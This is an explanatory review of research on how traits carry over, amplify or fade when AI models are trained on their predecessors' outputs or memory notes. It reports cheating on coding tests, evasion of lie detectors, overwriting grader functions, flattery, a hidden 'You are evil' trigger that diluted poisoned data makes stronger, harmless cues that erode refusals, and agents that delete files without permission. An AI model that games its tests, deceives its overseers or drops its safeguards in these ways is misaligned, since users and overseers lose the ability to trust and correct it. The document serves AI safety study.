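The developer can remove the direction that STIFLE finds, or amplify it to see what trait it represents. Amplifying it greatly made a model bring up its favourite animal in answers to questions about other subjects. Removing the right amount eliminated the animal preferences with almost no loss of skill. All these tests used one model, rank-8 adapters and animal preferences.

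STIFLE also assumes that the trait doesn't help with the tasks. This is reasonable for a love of owls but doubtful for haste, because an agent that skips checks finishes sooner. The transcripts that teach the most about getting work done may therefore also teach the most haste, and the method would then fail to separate the two. Egan and colleagues think such overlap is unlikely for the traits that subliminal learning is known to carry. But in earlier experiments, many of the habits that agents picked up from memory were about finishing tasks.

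### Honest answers that taught cheating

In the two-option example, agents with notes wrote 1,000 transcripts, and in 600 of them the agent asked before deleting a file. If the developer kept only those 600, the model that best fit them would always ask. A filter that recognised every bad action should therefore produce good training data even from biased agents.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested this idea with coding problems. Each problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong. A solution could pass the wrong test only by treating its input as a special case, which the researchers counted as cheating. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They then produced ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, filtered these again with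 another model and checked what remained by hand. Finally, they trained GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers without the prompt that had encouraged cheating.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more than it had before training. When the researchers left the encouraging prompt in the training data, the same answers made the model cheat less. The model trained on honest answers without the prompt cheated nearly as much as one trained only on cheating answers with the prompt. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the honest answers, because a model that sees the prompt while training on cheating answers can learn to cheat only when told to.

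The answers were honest, but the reasoning before them was often less honest. The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered working around the incorrect test and then wrote the correct function anyway. Because the filter had judged the final code, training also reinforced the habit of thinking about how to satisfy the tests.

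This is a serious objection to calling the result subliminal. To test how much the effect depended on a shared starting model, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated at high rates, cheated less. But all of them cheated more than they did after training on the same answers with the prompt left in. Something readable in the text must therefore have contributed, though GPT-4o-mini showed the strongest effect and may also have learned something subliminally. Training on the code without the reasoning would help separate the explanations, but the researchers did not report such a test.

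The mixed results would make sense if the data teach models both to think about the tests and to answer honestly in the end. A model that rarely thought about cheating would mainly learn to consider it, while one that already cheated often would mainly learn to stop. The dataset had only 146 examples, and the researchers confirmed the effect only in this setting and a multiple-choice version of it.

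For the coding company, readable reasoning is probably a bigger problem than hidden signals in numbers. Suppose an agent reads the shared notes and writes, "Users don't like confirmation requests, but this is a bank account, so I'll ask." A filter based on actions would keep this transcript as a good example. A successor trained on it without the notes would see an agent that asks but assumes users don't want to be asked.

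### Leaving the prompt in

If removing a prompt before training can push a behaviour into the weights, adding one might keep it out. In inoculation prompting, when the training data show an unwanted trait, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show that trait. After training, the model shows less of the trait when the instruction is absent.

The two-option example suggests why. The untrained model deletes without asking 10% of the time, and training raises that rate because it is 40% in the data. If an added instruction already makes the untrained model delete without asking 40% of the time, the rates match and the model has nothing to learn about deleting. If the instruction raised the model's rate to 70%, training would lower it. How much of this carries over to sessions without the instruction depends on how the model generalises.

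Wichers and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested this reasoning in a simple setting where ordinary training made a model's replies both playful and brief. When the model was trained with a request for brief replies and then tested without it, its replies kept almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. The arithmetic also predicts that training will reduce a trait if the instruction asks for more of it than training would have rewarded, and they found a case of this overshoot.

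In transcripts from agents with memory, the notes can serve as the instruction. A model that reads the notes already deletes without asking 40% of the time. If the company leaves the notes in the transcripts, training on them doesn't push the model to change that habit, and the successor should still delete without asking only about 10% of the time when its folder is empty. If the company strips the notes out to save space or protect privacy, training on the same transcripts pushes that 10% towards 40%. Keeping the notes prevents this only for behavior they explain. If the company picked out the fastest sessions and agents deleted without asking in 60% of those, training would raise the rate even with the notes included.

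Recontextualisation goes further by changing the prompt both when the model produces answers and when it trains on them. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) had models answer under a prompt that discouraged some misbehaviour, then trained them on those answers under a more permissive prompt. In one experiment, a lie detector caught only 70% of lies, and the reward favoured the lies it missed. The researchers generated answers with a prompt that said "be honest" and trained the model on them as if the prompt had said "lie". This gave better results than ordinary training when every deceptive answer received no credit.

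In another experiment, the reward came from a crude measure of quality, such as the number of keywords. Using the same prompt at both stages made models exploit the measure more, even when the prompt told them not to. A more permissive prompt in training reduced the exploitation. A general invitation to overfit the measure worked better than a description of the exact trick, so a developer may not need to know in advance which bad habit the reward will encourage. According to a version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, the method also made models less likely to overwrite the functions that graded them or to flatter users.

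Recontextualisation has drawbacks. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, it reduced deception from 11.2% to 6.0%, while ordinary training reduced it to 4.4%. Some models also became slightly worse at following instructions, perhaps because they had trained on many answers that ignored the prompt. Nobody has shown that the benefit lasts through very long training runs.

Inoculation can also leave behind a trait that some prompts still bring out. The clearest example involves emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained models on insecure code under a prompt that described a malicious, evil assistant. The models behaved normally with ordinary prompts, but a prompt like "You are evil" easily brought out the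 misalignment, and even prompts about writing code brought out some of it.

Clean data can make such a hidden trigger stronger. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on cheating answers under an inoculation prompt, and about 7% of its responses were misaligned, similar to the rate for the untrained model. When they mixed these examples with four times as many clean ones under an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 16%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt stayed the same. Their explanation is that the clean examples teach the model which feature of the prompt goes with the bad behaviour.

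The company's training data could easily be a similar mixture of hasty sessions that include the shared notes and careful sessions from before the notes existed. A successor trained on both might ask for permission whenever its folder is empty, yet respond to the old notes more strongly than the original model did. The company would miss this if it tested the successor only without the notes.

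## Whether trained-in traits grow, persist or fade over repeated rounds

A habit trained into one successor's weights may fade within a few models, persist, or grow stronger. At the coding company, this depends partly on whether each generation of agents writes its own notes and the company trains the next generation on them too.

### What the odds predict

In the two-option example, the notes multiply the odds of deleting a file without asking by six, from 1:9 to 2:3, which raises the probability from 10% to 40%. If the company trains this effect into a successor and then throws the notes away, the successor still deletes the file without asking 40% of the time. A model trained on the successor's transcripts learns the same rate, as does every model after that.

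If every generation instead works with notes that have the same effect, each round of training adds another factor of six:

odds after n rounds = 1/9 × 6ⁿ.

The rate rises to 40% after one round, 80% after two and 96% after three (odds of 2:3, 4:1 and 24:1). If the weights were frozen, the same notes could never raise the rate above 40%, because every session would start again from 10%.

This calculation assumes that training copies the teacher perfectly and that the notes always have the same effect. If training passed on only half of the total change in the log odds, the successors' rate would be 21%, 30% and 35% after the first three rounds, and it would level off at 40%. The notes might also lose their effect, since an agent that already skips confirmations learns little from a note about skipping them. On the other hand, hasty agents might write bolder notes than their predecessors.

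The effect of imperfect copying depends on which weights each round starts from. Suppose the company has dropped the notes and trains every successor from the original weights. Each successor then starts at 10% and has to learn the habit again. If it picks up 90% of its predecessor's shift in log odds from that baseline, the rate falls from 40% to 17% over ten rounds. Under continued training, a successor starts with the habit already in place, and training on its predecessor's transcripts does not push it to change.

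Traits can also drift by chance. If a model deletes without asking 40% of the time, the share in a sample of 30 transcripts will typically be off by about nine percentage points. With 1,000 transcripts, the typical error is about 1.5 points. A successor trained on the sample copies this error, so a chain of models trained on small datasets can drift far from the original rate even if nothing in the training favors a change.

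### Copies of copies

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to seven traits when models train on their predecessors' output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The traits were a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, flattery, cynicism about human nature, pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment, which here meant giving risky financial advice.

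In each run, the researchers trained a seed model on a small set of examples that displayed the trait. They sampled text from the seed model, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. For ordinary fine-tuning, the text was answers to requests for advice about work, health and other personal matters. For document training, the models wrote free-form documents to roughly imitate AI-written text on the internet. Each round normally started from the original weights.

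GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. If s(M) is a model's average score and M_j is the model after round j, a run counts as amplification when

s(M_j) − s(M_seed) ≥ 15 for some j ≥ 4.

A single high score from the fourth round onwards meets the definition, so temporary spikes count. But the definition excludes slow growth, such as a trait that rises by ten points and stays there.

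Amplification was rare, occurring in only 12 of 270 trials of document training. In ordinary fine-tuning, it depended on tiny differences in the data. The lucky trait grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40, but with 26 seed examples it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round. Chance errors in small samples could explain some of this, because larger samples made the scores much steadier. With 250 or 1,000 examples per round, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted for 20 rounds.

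This agrees with the theory of iterated learning, in which learners with a fixed prior return to it very slowly if each one gets plenty of data from the last. Roe and colleagues see the result as good news for safety, because a new generation reliably shows a trait only as much as the previous one did. The result is less reassuring about permanence, because a trait can persist without growing. If it holds steady for 20 rounds, it is still present 19 generations after the model that was trained on the original examples.

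The researchers also repeated cases of amplification from ordinary fine-tuning with new random seeds, which set the chance elements of sampling and training. When they kept the original seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts. When they retrained the seed model as well, it grew in only one of 170, but the retrained models often lacked the trait at the start. For hopelessness, increasing the number of examples from 14 to 16 took a seed model from barely showing the trait to showing it clearly. Many of the 169 failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a well-established trait would grow. With the original seed model, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 attempts under the standard method. Some of the document-training cases also recurred when the researchers changed the batch size or the learning rate.

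As a trait grew, the model usually became less coherent. Lucky models ended up producing little but emojis, and hopeless ones apologised repeatedly. Roe and colleagues argue that this makes amplification self-defeating, since nobody would keep using such a model. But flattering models could stay fluent on the surface while praising users' plans to stop taking their medication. An agent that never asks for permission could likewise write good code, so incoherence may not protect much against the kind of drift that matters here.

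A trait can also fade from a model's answers faster than it fades inside the model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a subliminally transmitted trait through three lineages of ten generations. A keyword search found the trait in 100 of 180 answers in the first generation and 38 of 180 in the tenth, and most of the decline came in the early generations. The original model never showed the trait in 300 answers. The study also used a probe to estimate the trait's strength from the models' activations. This estimate fell much less after the first generation, and in one layer it was still 58% of the first teacher's value by the tenth generation. A developer who looked only at answers might conclude that the trait was disappearing when much of it remained and a different prompt or training method could bring it out.

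### Preferring the newest model

Roe's team found that traits grew reliably with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, as if users always preferred the newest version. Each round started from the previous round's weights.

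The two-option example shows why this can amplify a habit that plain copying would only preserve. Suppose the latest model deletes without asking 40% of the time and the original model 10%. The chosen answer deletes without asking and the rejected one asks first in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of pairs, while the reverse is true in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. Training therefore favors deleting without asking six times as often as it favors asking first.

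DPO's β setting controls how strongly training holds a model to a reference model, which here is the model the round started from. If β is 1, the model that best fits these pairs has six times its starting odds of showing the habit. Starting from the original weights gives odds of 2:3, or 40% again. Starting from the latest weights gives 4:1, or 80%, because training adds the difference from the original model to weights that already contain it. In the following round, the habit wins 36 times as often as it loses, and the best-fitting odds are 144:1, or more than 99%.

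A smaller β moves the best-fitting model further in both versions, so reinitialisation would not guarantee a stable rate if training ran to the end. In the experiments, though, reinitialisation nearly always prevented amplification. The only exceptions combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each round, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second round. Under continued training, the lucky and bliss traits grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The models mostly remained coherent, although their sentences became much shorter.

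Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual training after a model's initial development. Their own results suggest that carrying weights over between rounds isn't enough, and that the training also seems to need to push repeatedly in one direction. When they continued document training without going back to the original weights, they found no amplification, although they tried this on only one small model. Continuing from the last round's weights also made little difference to the fine-tuning runs on hopelessness.

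The push in this experiment came from the original model, which the developer kept and used in every round to supply bad examples. Keeping an old model therefore doesn't limit drift by itself. A collective that regarded its ancestors as inferior could use them the same way.

### A harmless cue at every step

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found much stronger growth with a form of context distillation in which one model is both teacher and student. The context is a short cue f, added to the request x. The researchers adjust the weights by one small step, and the adjusted model becomes the teacher for the next step. In the off-policy version, leaving out the sum over tokens, the update is essentially

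θ_{n+1} = θ_n − η ∇_θ KL(p_{θ_n}(· | x, f) ‖ p_θ(· | x)),

where η is the step size and ∇_θ is the slope of the loss with respect to the student's weights, taken at θ_n. The researchers also tested an on-policy version.

The training requests were 20 harmful questions that the original models declined to answer. The researchers used two harmless cues, "Excellent" and "I like Owls", and a control cue, "Do not help with my request". They then measured how often the trained models complied with 440 other harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test.

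Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B. This took only four passes through the 20 questions for Phi-4 (80 updates) and six for Qwen3 (120 updates). The owl cue raised Phi-4's rate to as much as 89%. On-policy training had smaller but still large effects, with rates of 47 to 57% for "Excellent" and 73% for the owl cue in Qwen3. The control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same.

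The odds calculation doesn't predict this. Before any training, giving the models either harmless cue left compliance unchanged or lowered it. If the cue had kept that effect, repeated distillation would have made the models no more compliant, and perhaps less. The cue's effect must have changed as the weights changed.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that repeated training amplifies the shift. The trained models did differ from the originals mostly in the first few tokens. A safety habit could plausibly fail there, because a model that doesn't begin with a refusal is more likely to go on and answer. The researchers present this account of the cue as a hypothesis, and it does not yet explain which cues are dangerous.

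Another experiment shows that the changing teacher was essential to the rise in compliance. Compliance did not rise when the researchers kept the original model as the teacher throughout, or when they fine-tuned the models on the original teacher's 20 safe answers. Earlier experiments with context distillation had also been less stable when teacher and student changed together, but the damage there was poor scores in a game.

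Larger models were more vulnerable. Among six Qwen3 models, the smallest (0.6 billion weights) complied less often after training, while compliance in the largest (32 billion) rose by 64 percentage points. The researchers think this is because larger models respond more strongly to context, so there is more for distillation to copy. Smaller models also complied more often before training, so they had less room to get worse.

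In a more realistic version, a second model played a user who gave feedback, much as in the experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues. The simulated user was told to accept refusals and be positive. At first it praised the model for declining, yet Qwen3 14B's compliance rose from 31% to as much as 64% with off-policy training and 55% with on-policy training. In the on-policy version, the user also praised unsafe answers once they appeared, because it praised everything. Real users might object to some of those answers, but users who had asked for them probably wouldn't.

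### Which requests are dangerous to train on

Training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not make the models misaligned. To find harmless requests that did, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took a separate set of questions, with harmful answers from a model corrupted in their earlier experiments and safe answers from the original model. For each harmless request, they estimated how much one training update on it would make the harmful answers more likely relative to the safe ones. They trained on the requests with the highest estimates and repeated the selection as the model changed.

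With these requests and off-policy training, compliance reached 83% in Qwen3 14B and 70% in Phi-4 14B. Every training request and every cue was harmless, so a developer who read the data would have found nothing wrong. This shows that harmless data can cause the failure. But assembling the data took a deliberate search, and the results with random requests suggest that the failure seldom happens by accident.

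A few harmful requests among many harmless ones could be a more common problem. When only five of the 20 requests were harmful, off-policy training still raised compliance to about 72% in Qwen3 and 90% in Phi-4, while on-policy training on the same mixture lowered Qwen3's rate to 14%. A company that trains on real conversations will almost certainly have some refusals in its data, so it could not rely on the reassuring result from random harmless requests.

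The headline figures come from the worst point of each run. If training continues long enough, the models collapse and repeat the feedback or a single phrase. The researchers excluded models that gave nonsensical answers more than 5% of the time, then picked the stage of training with the highest scores on a set of validation questions. At that stage, the models did as well as before on school mathematics and following instructions. Collapse would eventually reveal the problem, but a developer who tested only for ability could release a dangerous model before then.

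### Why the two sets of experiments disagree

The table compares the main training methods. Roe's team ran the experiments without a cue, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran those with one.

| Method | What the next model learns from | Starting weights | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | The last model's text | Original | Steady or fading |
| Document training | The last model's text | Original | Steady or fading; growth in 12 of 270 trials |
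| Document training, continued | The model's own text | Last round's | No growth |
| DPO | A preference for the latest model over the original | Original | Growth in one configuration |
| DPO, continued | A preference for the latest model over the original | Last round's | Reliable growth |
| Distillation with a harmless cue | The current model's probabilities with the cue | Last update's | Strong growth, then collapse |
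| Distillation with a frozen teacher | The original model's probabilities with the cue | Last update's | No growth |

In the fine-tuning and document experiments, each model after the seed could only copy what the previous one had written, and copying mistakes usually weakened the trait. With a cue, every update starts from a new difference between the model with the cue and the model without it. Continued DPO has a similar source of change because it keeps comparing the latest model with the original.

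The methods also differ in how much of the teacher's behavior they copy. A tendency that shows up once in a thousand answers will probably be missing from a sample of 250. Distillation copies the teacher's probabilities, so it can pass on even a slightly higher chance that an answer opens with something other than a refusal. But copying probabilities alone did not make traits grow when the teacher stayed the same.

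Finally, the amount of training in a round differs between experiments. Each of Roe's rounds was a complete training run, whereas the self-distilled models got a new teacher after each small update. A company that replaces the teacher only when it releases a new model would need years to make 100 replacements, though each could bring a much larger change. Cursor's live training, with a release as often as every five hours, could in principle make 100 replacements in three weeks.

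The company in the example falls between these cases. Its agents write new notes in every generation, which is similar to repeatedly adding a cue, but it trains each successor in one long run on many transcripts. Neither paper tested that combination. The results suggest that a habit would at least persist if the data contained many examples of it, and that it could grow if the notes kept reinforcing it and each successor started from the last one's weights. Choosing which transcripts to keep could also reinforce the habit, even without notes.

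### Safety lost while learning something else

A successor could also become less careful because its training never calls for care. Shao and colleagues tested models that had improved themselves with a method called Absolute-Zero, in which one model invents coding problems, learns to solve them, and has its solutions checked by running the code. The table shows the percentage of safe responses in three tests, and the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused, before and after this training.

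| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 figures fell. Most of the losses were moderate, but the coding models almost stopped refusing to write malicious code. They also became much better at their work. The smaller one's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 54.0% to 72.6%, so a developer who looked only at performance would have seen only an improvement.

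The researchers trained two of the models themselves for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps to see how the loss of safety developed. Safety declined gradually, and no single step was clearly to blame. This resembles continued training, because the model at each step produces the data for the next. But each model went through only one run, so the results don't show whether a second run would reduce safety by as much again. The smaller coding model's refusals of malicious code could hardly have fallen any further.

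The researchers found nothing harmful in the problems and solutions the models had written. They then fine-tuned the original 7B coding model directly on the correct solutions instead of using reward-based training. Its safe responses on HarmBench fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-training. Shao and colleagues suspect that pressure to perform well is the main cause. Their comparison doesn't isolate that pressure, since both methods train the model towards correct solutions and may change its weights by different amounts. It does show that successive rounds of training on harmless, correct work can reduce refusals even when the data contains no bad examples to filter out.

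SEAgent, an agent that learns to use computer programs by setting itself harder and harder tasks, showed a similar loss. Before this training, it refused to put a frightening picture into a video to scare viewers, but afterwards it went ahead. Across 140 risky tasks, the share it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Some of that increase may reflect skill, because SEAgent had become much better at using software. But judges also found unsafe intentions more often in most risk categories, which greater skill would not explain.

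The company's agents may lose the habit of asking permission as easily as the habit of refusing. If nearly all of the training tasks reward finished code and none involves a supplier's bank details, training does not reinforce asking. Deleting the shared notes before training would not prevent this, because the loss would come from the training tasks rather than the notes.

### A loss of 1% per generation

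Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey of security threats, warn that a 1% loss of safety in each generation adds up to a loss of about 40% after 50 generations. The sum is right. If each model keeps 99% of its predecessor's compliance with safety rules, the share left after 50 generations is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

which is a loss of 39.5%. But the survey assumes the 1% and does not measure it, and the result depends heavily on the rate staying constant. At 0.5% per generation, the loss after 50 generations is 22%, and at 2% it is 64%. If the loss starts at 1% and halves every generation, the total never exceeds 2%.

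None of the experiments supports a constant rate of change over close to 50 generations. In Roe's experiments, traits often stayed level when there was enough data. In the lineages that carried a subliminal trait, its expression fell by an average of about 10% per generation, but most of the decline came early. By contrast, self-distillation with a cue destroyed most of the models' refusals within 120 updates. Lin and colleagues say that the accumulation is not linear and may speed up abruptly past a threshold. They cite Han and colleagues' work on agents that suddenly start behaving badly. But those agents drifted through their accumulated experience over a few rounds, which is weak evidence about dozens of generations of retraining.

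A developer who compares each model only with the one before it could approve every step of a decline that a fairly small test against the first model would reveal. Suppose a model follows a safety rule 90% of the time and its successor 89.1%. The developer would need roughly 9,000 test cases per model to distinguish that difference from chance by two standard errors. After ten generations of decline at this pace, the rate would be about 81%, and roughly 130 cases per model would be enough to distinguish the latest model from the first.

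## How the choice of training data steers the drift

The company's agents finish thousands of sessions a week, far more than it needs to train a successor, so a person or a program has to choose which transcripts to use. If the agents acted more hastily in the chosen transcripts than in the rest, the successor will probably be hastier than the agents, even if training copies behavior perfectly and nobody writes any new notes. Choosing transcripts in which the agents acted more carefully could make the successor more careful.

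### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders have a formula for this. Suppose a flock's fleeces weigh 4 kg on average, and a farmer breeds only from sheep whose fleeces average 5 kg. The difference of 1 kg is the selection differential, S. The lambs won't average 5 kg, because some of their parents had heavy fleeces thanks to good pasture. The share of the difference that reaches the next generation is the heritability, h², and the average changes by

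R = h² × S.

If h² is 0.4, the lambs' fleeces will average 4.4 kg. For a successor, S is the difference between the average kept transcript and the average of all transcripts, and h² is the share of that difference that training passes on. This share can be close to 1 because a successor learns from the transcript itself, including whatever got into it by chance, whereas a lamb doesn't inherit the extra wool its mother grew because of good pasture.

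In 2026, a set of small experiments on value dynamics, the study of how values change in such loops, applied this idea to language models. The experimenter first trained Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it rated highest. The model then trained on those two.

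Two measurements describe such a round. Spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores for the value in question, such as riskiness. Agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences, so it runs from −1 to 1. Together they predict how far the kept answers will differ from the full set:

expected shift = spread × agreement.

Suppose six transcripts score 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for haste. Their average is 0.4 and their spread is about 0.3. With an agreement of 0.5, the expected shift is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A judge that kept only the transcripts scoring 0.3 and 0.8 would produce this shift, since their average is 0.55. If the next model matches its training data, it will also score about 0.55.

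Breeders would also multiply by a factor for how selective the judge is. For scores that follow a bell curve, this factor is about 0.95 when the best two of six are kept, so omitting it changes the result little. Keeping the best one in 100 raises the factor to about 2.5, and the expected shift in the example would then be 0.38. A population that trains on only a small fraction of what it writes can therefore change quickly even if its judge has only a mild preference.

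### How well the forecasts worked

The experimenter first predicted that the next model's value would equal the average of the kept answers. Over 340 rounds, this prediction was off by an average of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change. The product of spread and agreement accounted for about 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the rest.

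Predictions for whole runs did better. Using only measurements from the first round, the experimenter predicted a run's final value with an average error of 0.118, while a forecast of no change was off by 0.431. Most of the movement came in the early rounds, and the runs then levelled off.

Levelling off makes sense because selection uses up the variation it depends on. In a large set of transcripts, a yes-or-no habit that appears half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5. At 99% the standard deviation is about 0.1, and at 100% it is zero, so the judge's preferences no longer matter. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reverse the drift later, because if all the company's transcripts skip the check, a stricter judge has no careful ones to choose.

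Two interventions, each a single experiment, support this account. In one run, the answers had become so alike that the value was stuck. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the judge could move the value again. In another run, the model had become almost as risk-seeking as the scale allowed. Replacing the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer set agreement to −1, and the value fell.

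The experiments used small models and short loops, and covered only two values. They measured insecure code indirectly, by scoring what a model said about its coding habits rather than the code it wrote. Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in agreement during a run. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, these changes raised some values and lowered others.

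### Traits that nobody chose

A judge can also change a trait that it never considers, if that trait tends to come along with something the judge wants. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs].

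Here s is an output's score for the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training update changes that output's probability. The first term is a covariance, which is positive if the outputs that become more likely tend to have high scores. The second is an average that accounts for changes in the scores themselves. It is zero for any trait a reader can see in the text, such as skipping a check, because the same text gets the same score whichever model wrote it.

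Suppose 40% of the company's transcripts skip a check. An update that rewards fast work makes each of these 1.3 times as likely and each of the others 0.8 times as likely. These weights ω average 1, so the covariance is 0.4 × 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.12, and the share of transcripts that skip the check rises to 52%. An update that rewarded skipping checks with the same weights would have the same result.

Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a very small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with an answer suggested by "another person". The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were correct at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were correct 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. This is probably because, with four options,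 a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess. The equation's estimate came within 3.3 percentage points of the measured change in every condition.

The equation is more useful for explaining a change than for predicting one, because ω is known only after the update. The researchers suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an output shows an unwanted trait, but this works only for traits the developer has thought of.

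Deception could spread in the same way. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide which ones get computing power. If fooling the humans gets an AI more computing power than its ability warrants, selection favours deception as well as ability. Harris therefore suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. At the coding company, testing the finished program would remove the reward for impressing a reviewer, but it would still favour skipping checks if that saved time.

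### OpenAI's goblins

The clearest case in a commercial product was mostly harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several generations of its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff checked its verbal habits. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

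Goblin mentions rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigation found that they were concentrated in responses using ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained the personality with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style unintentionally gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned these creatures.

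The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions increased with that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it, though presumably from a much lower level. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the personality training to the model's general behaviour.

Reusing the model's outputs as training data could then reinforce the tic. If rewarded answers contain goblins and some of them go into the fine-tuning data, the next model is trained on goblins as a normal part of a good answer. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

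OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

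Removing the prompt helped with one model, but its successor showed the habit without ever having used the prompt. This closely resembles the claim about memory and successors, except that the habit began with reinforcement learning rather than context distillation. OpenAI also doesn't separate how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused outputs and how much from other training, so the case is only suggestive evidence for the loop.

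More generally, a correction can arrive a generation late if the developer starts training one generation before understanding the previous one. Goblins were also unusually easy to find, since users noticed them and staff could search for the word. Staff couldn't find transcripts in which an agent should have asked permission but didn't by searching for a single word.

### When the judge changes too

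If a developer uses its latest model to choose training transcripts, each new model also becomes the new judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes this from a model adapting to a fixed judge. If the judge's preferences shift with the population's, the standard for choosing transcripts drifts too.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when the preferences of whoever selects a model's training data shift towards what the model produces. The paper is about human users, but its mathematics could also describe an AI judge. If the model trains only on its own selected outputs, an output with a large enough early advantage, both in the model and in the selector's preferences, eventually replaces all others. Which output this is can depend on the starting conditions.

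A simplified version with two kinds of transcript, careful and hasty, shows why this matters. The judge's preference, w, runs from −1 for careful work to 1 for hasty work, and each round multiplies the odds of haste by e^w. The population starts out 90% hasty, but the judge still slightly prefers care, with w = −0.2. If the judge never changes, the hasty share falls to 55% after ten rounds and 14% after 20.

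Now suppose w moves halfway towards the hasty share minus the careful share after each round. The first round lowers the hasty share to 88%, but that majority is still large enough to move w to 0.28. The judge then selects for haste, and the hasty share rises to 91%, 94% and 97% over the next three rounds.

Wei and colleagues also proved that mixing a large enough share of fixed reference data into every round gives the system a single stable outcome, wherever it starts. The reference data can be imperfect as long as they stay the same.

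### Whether real judges drift

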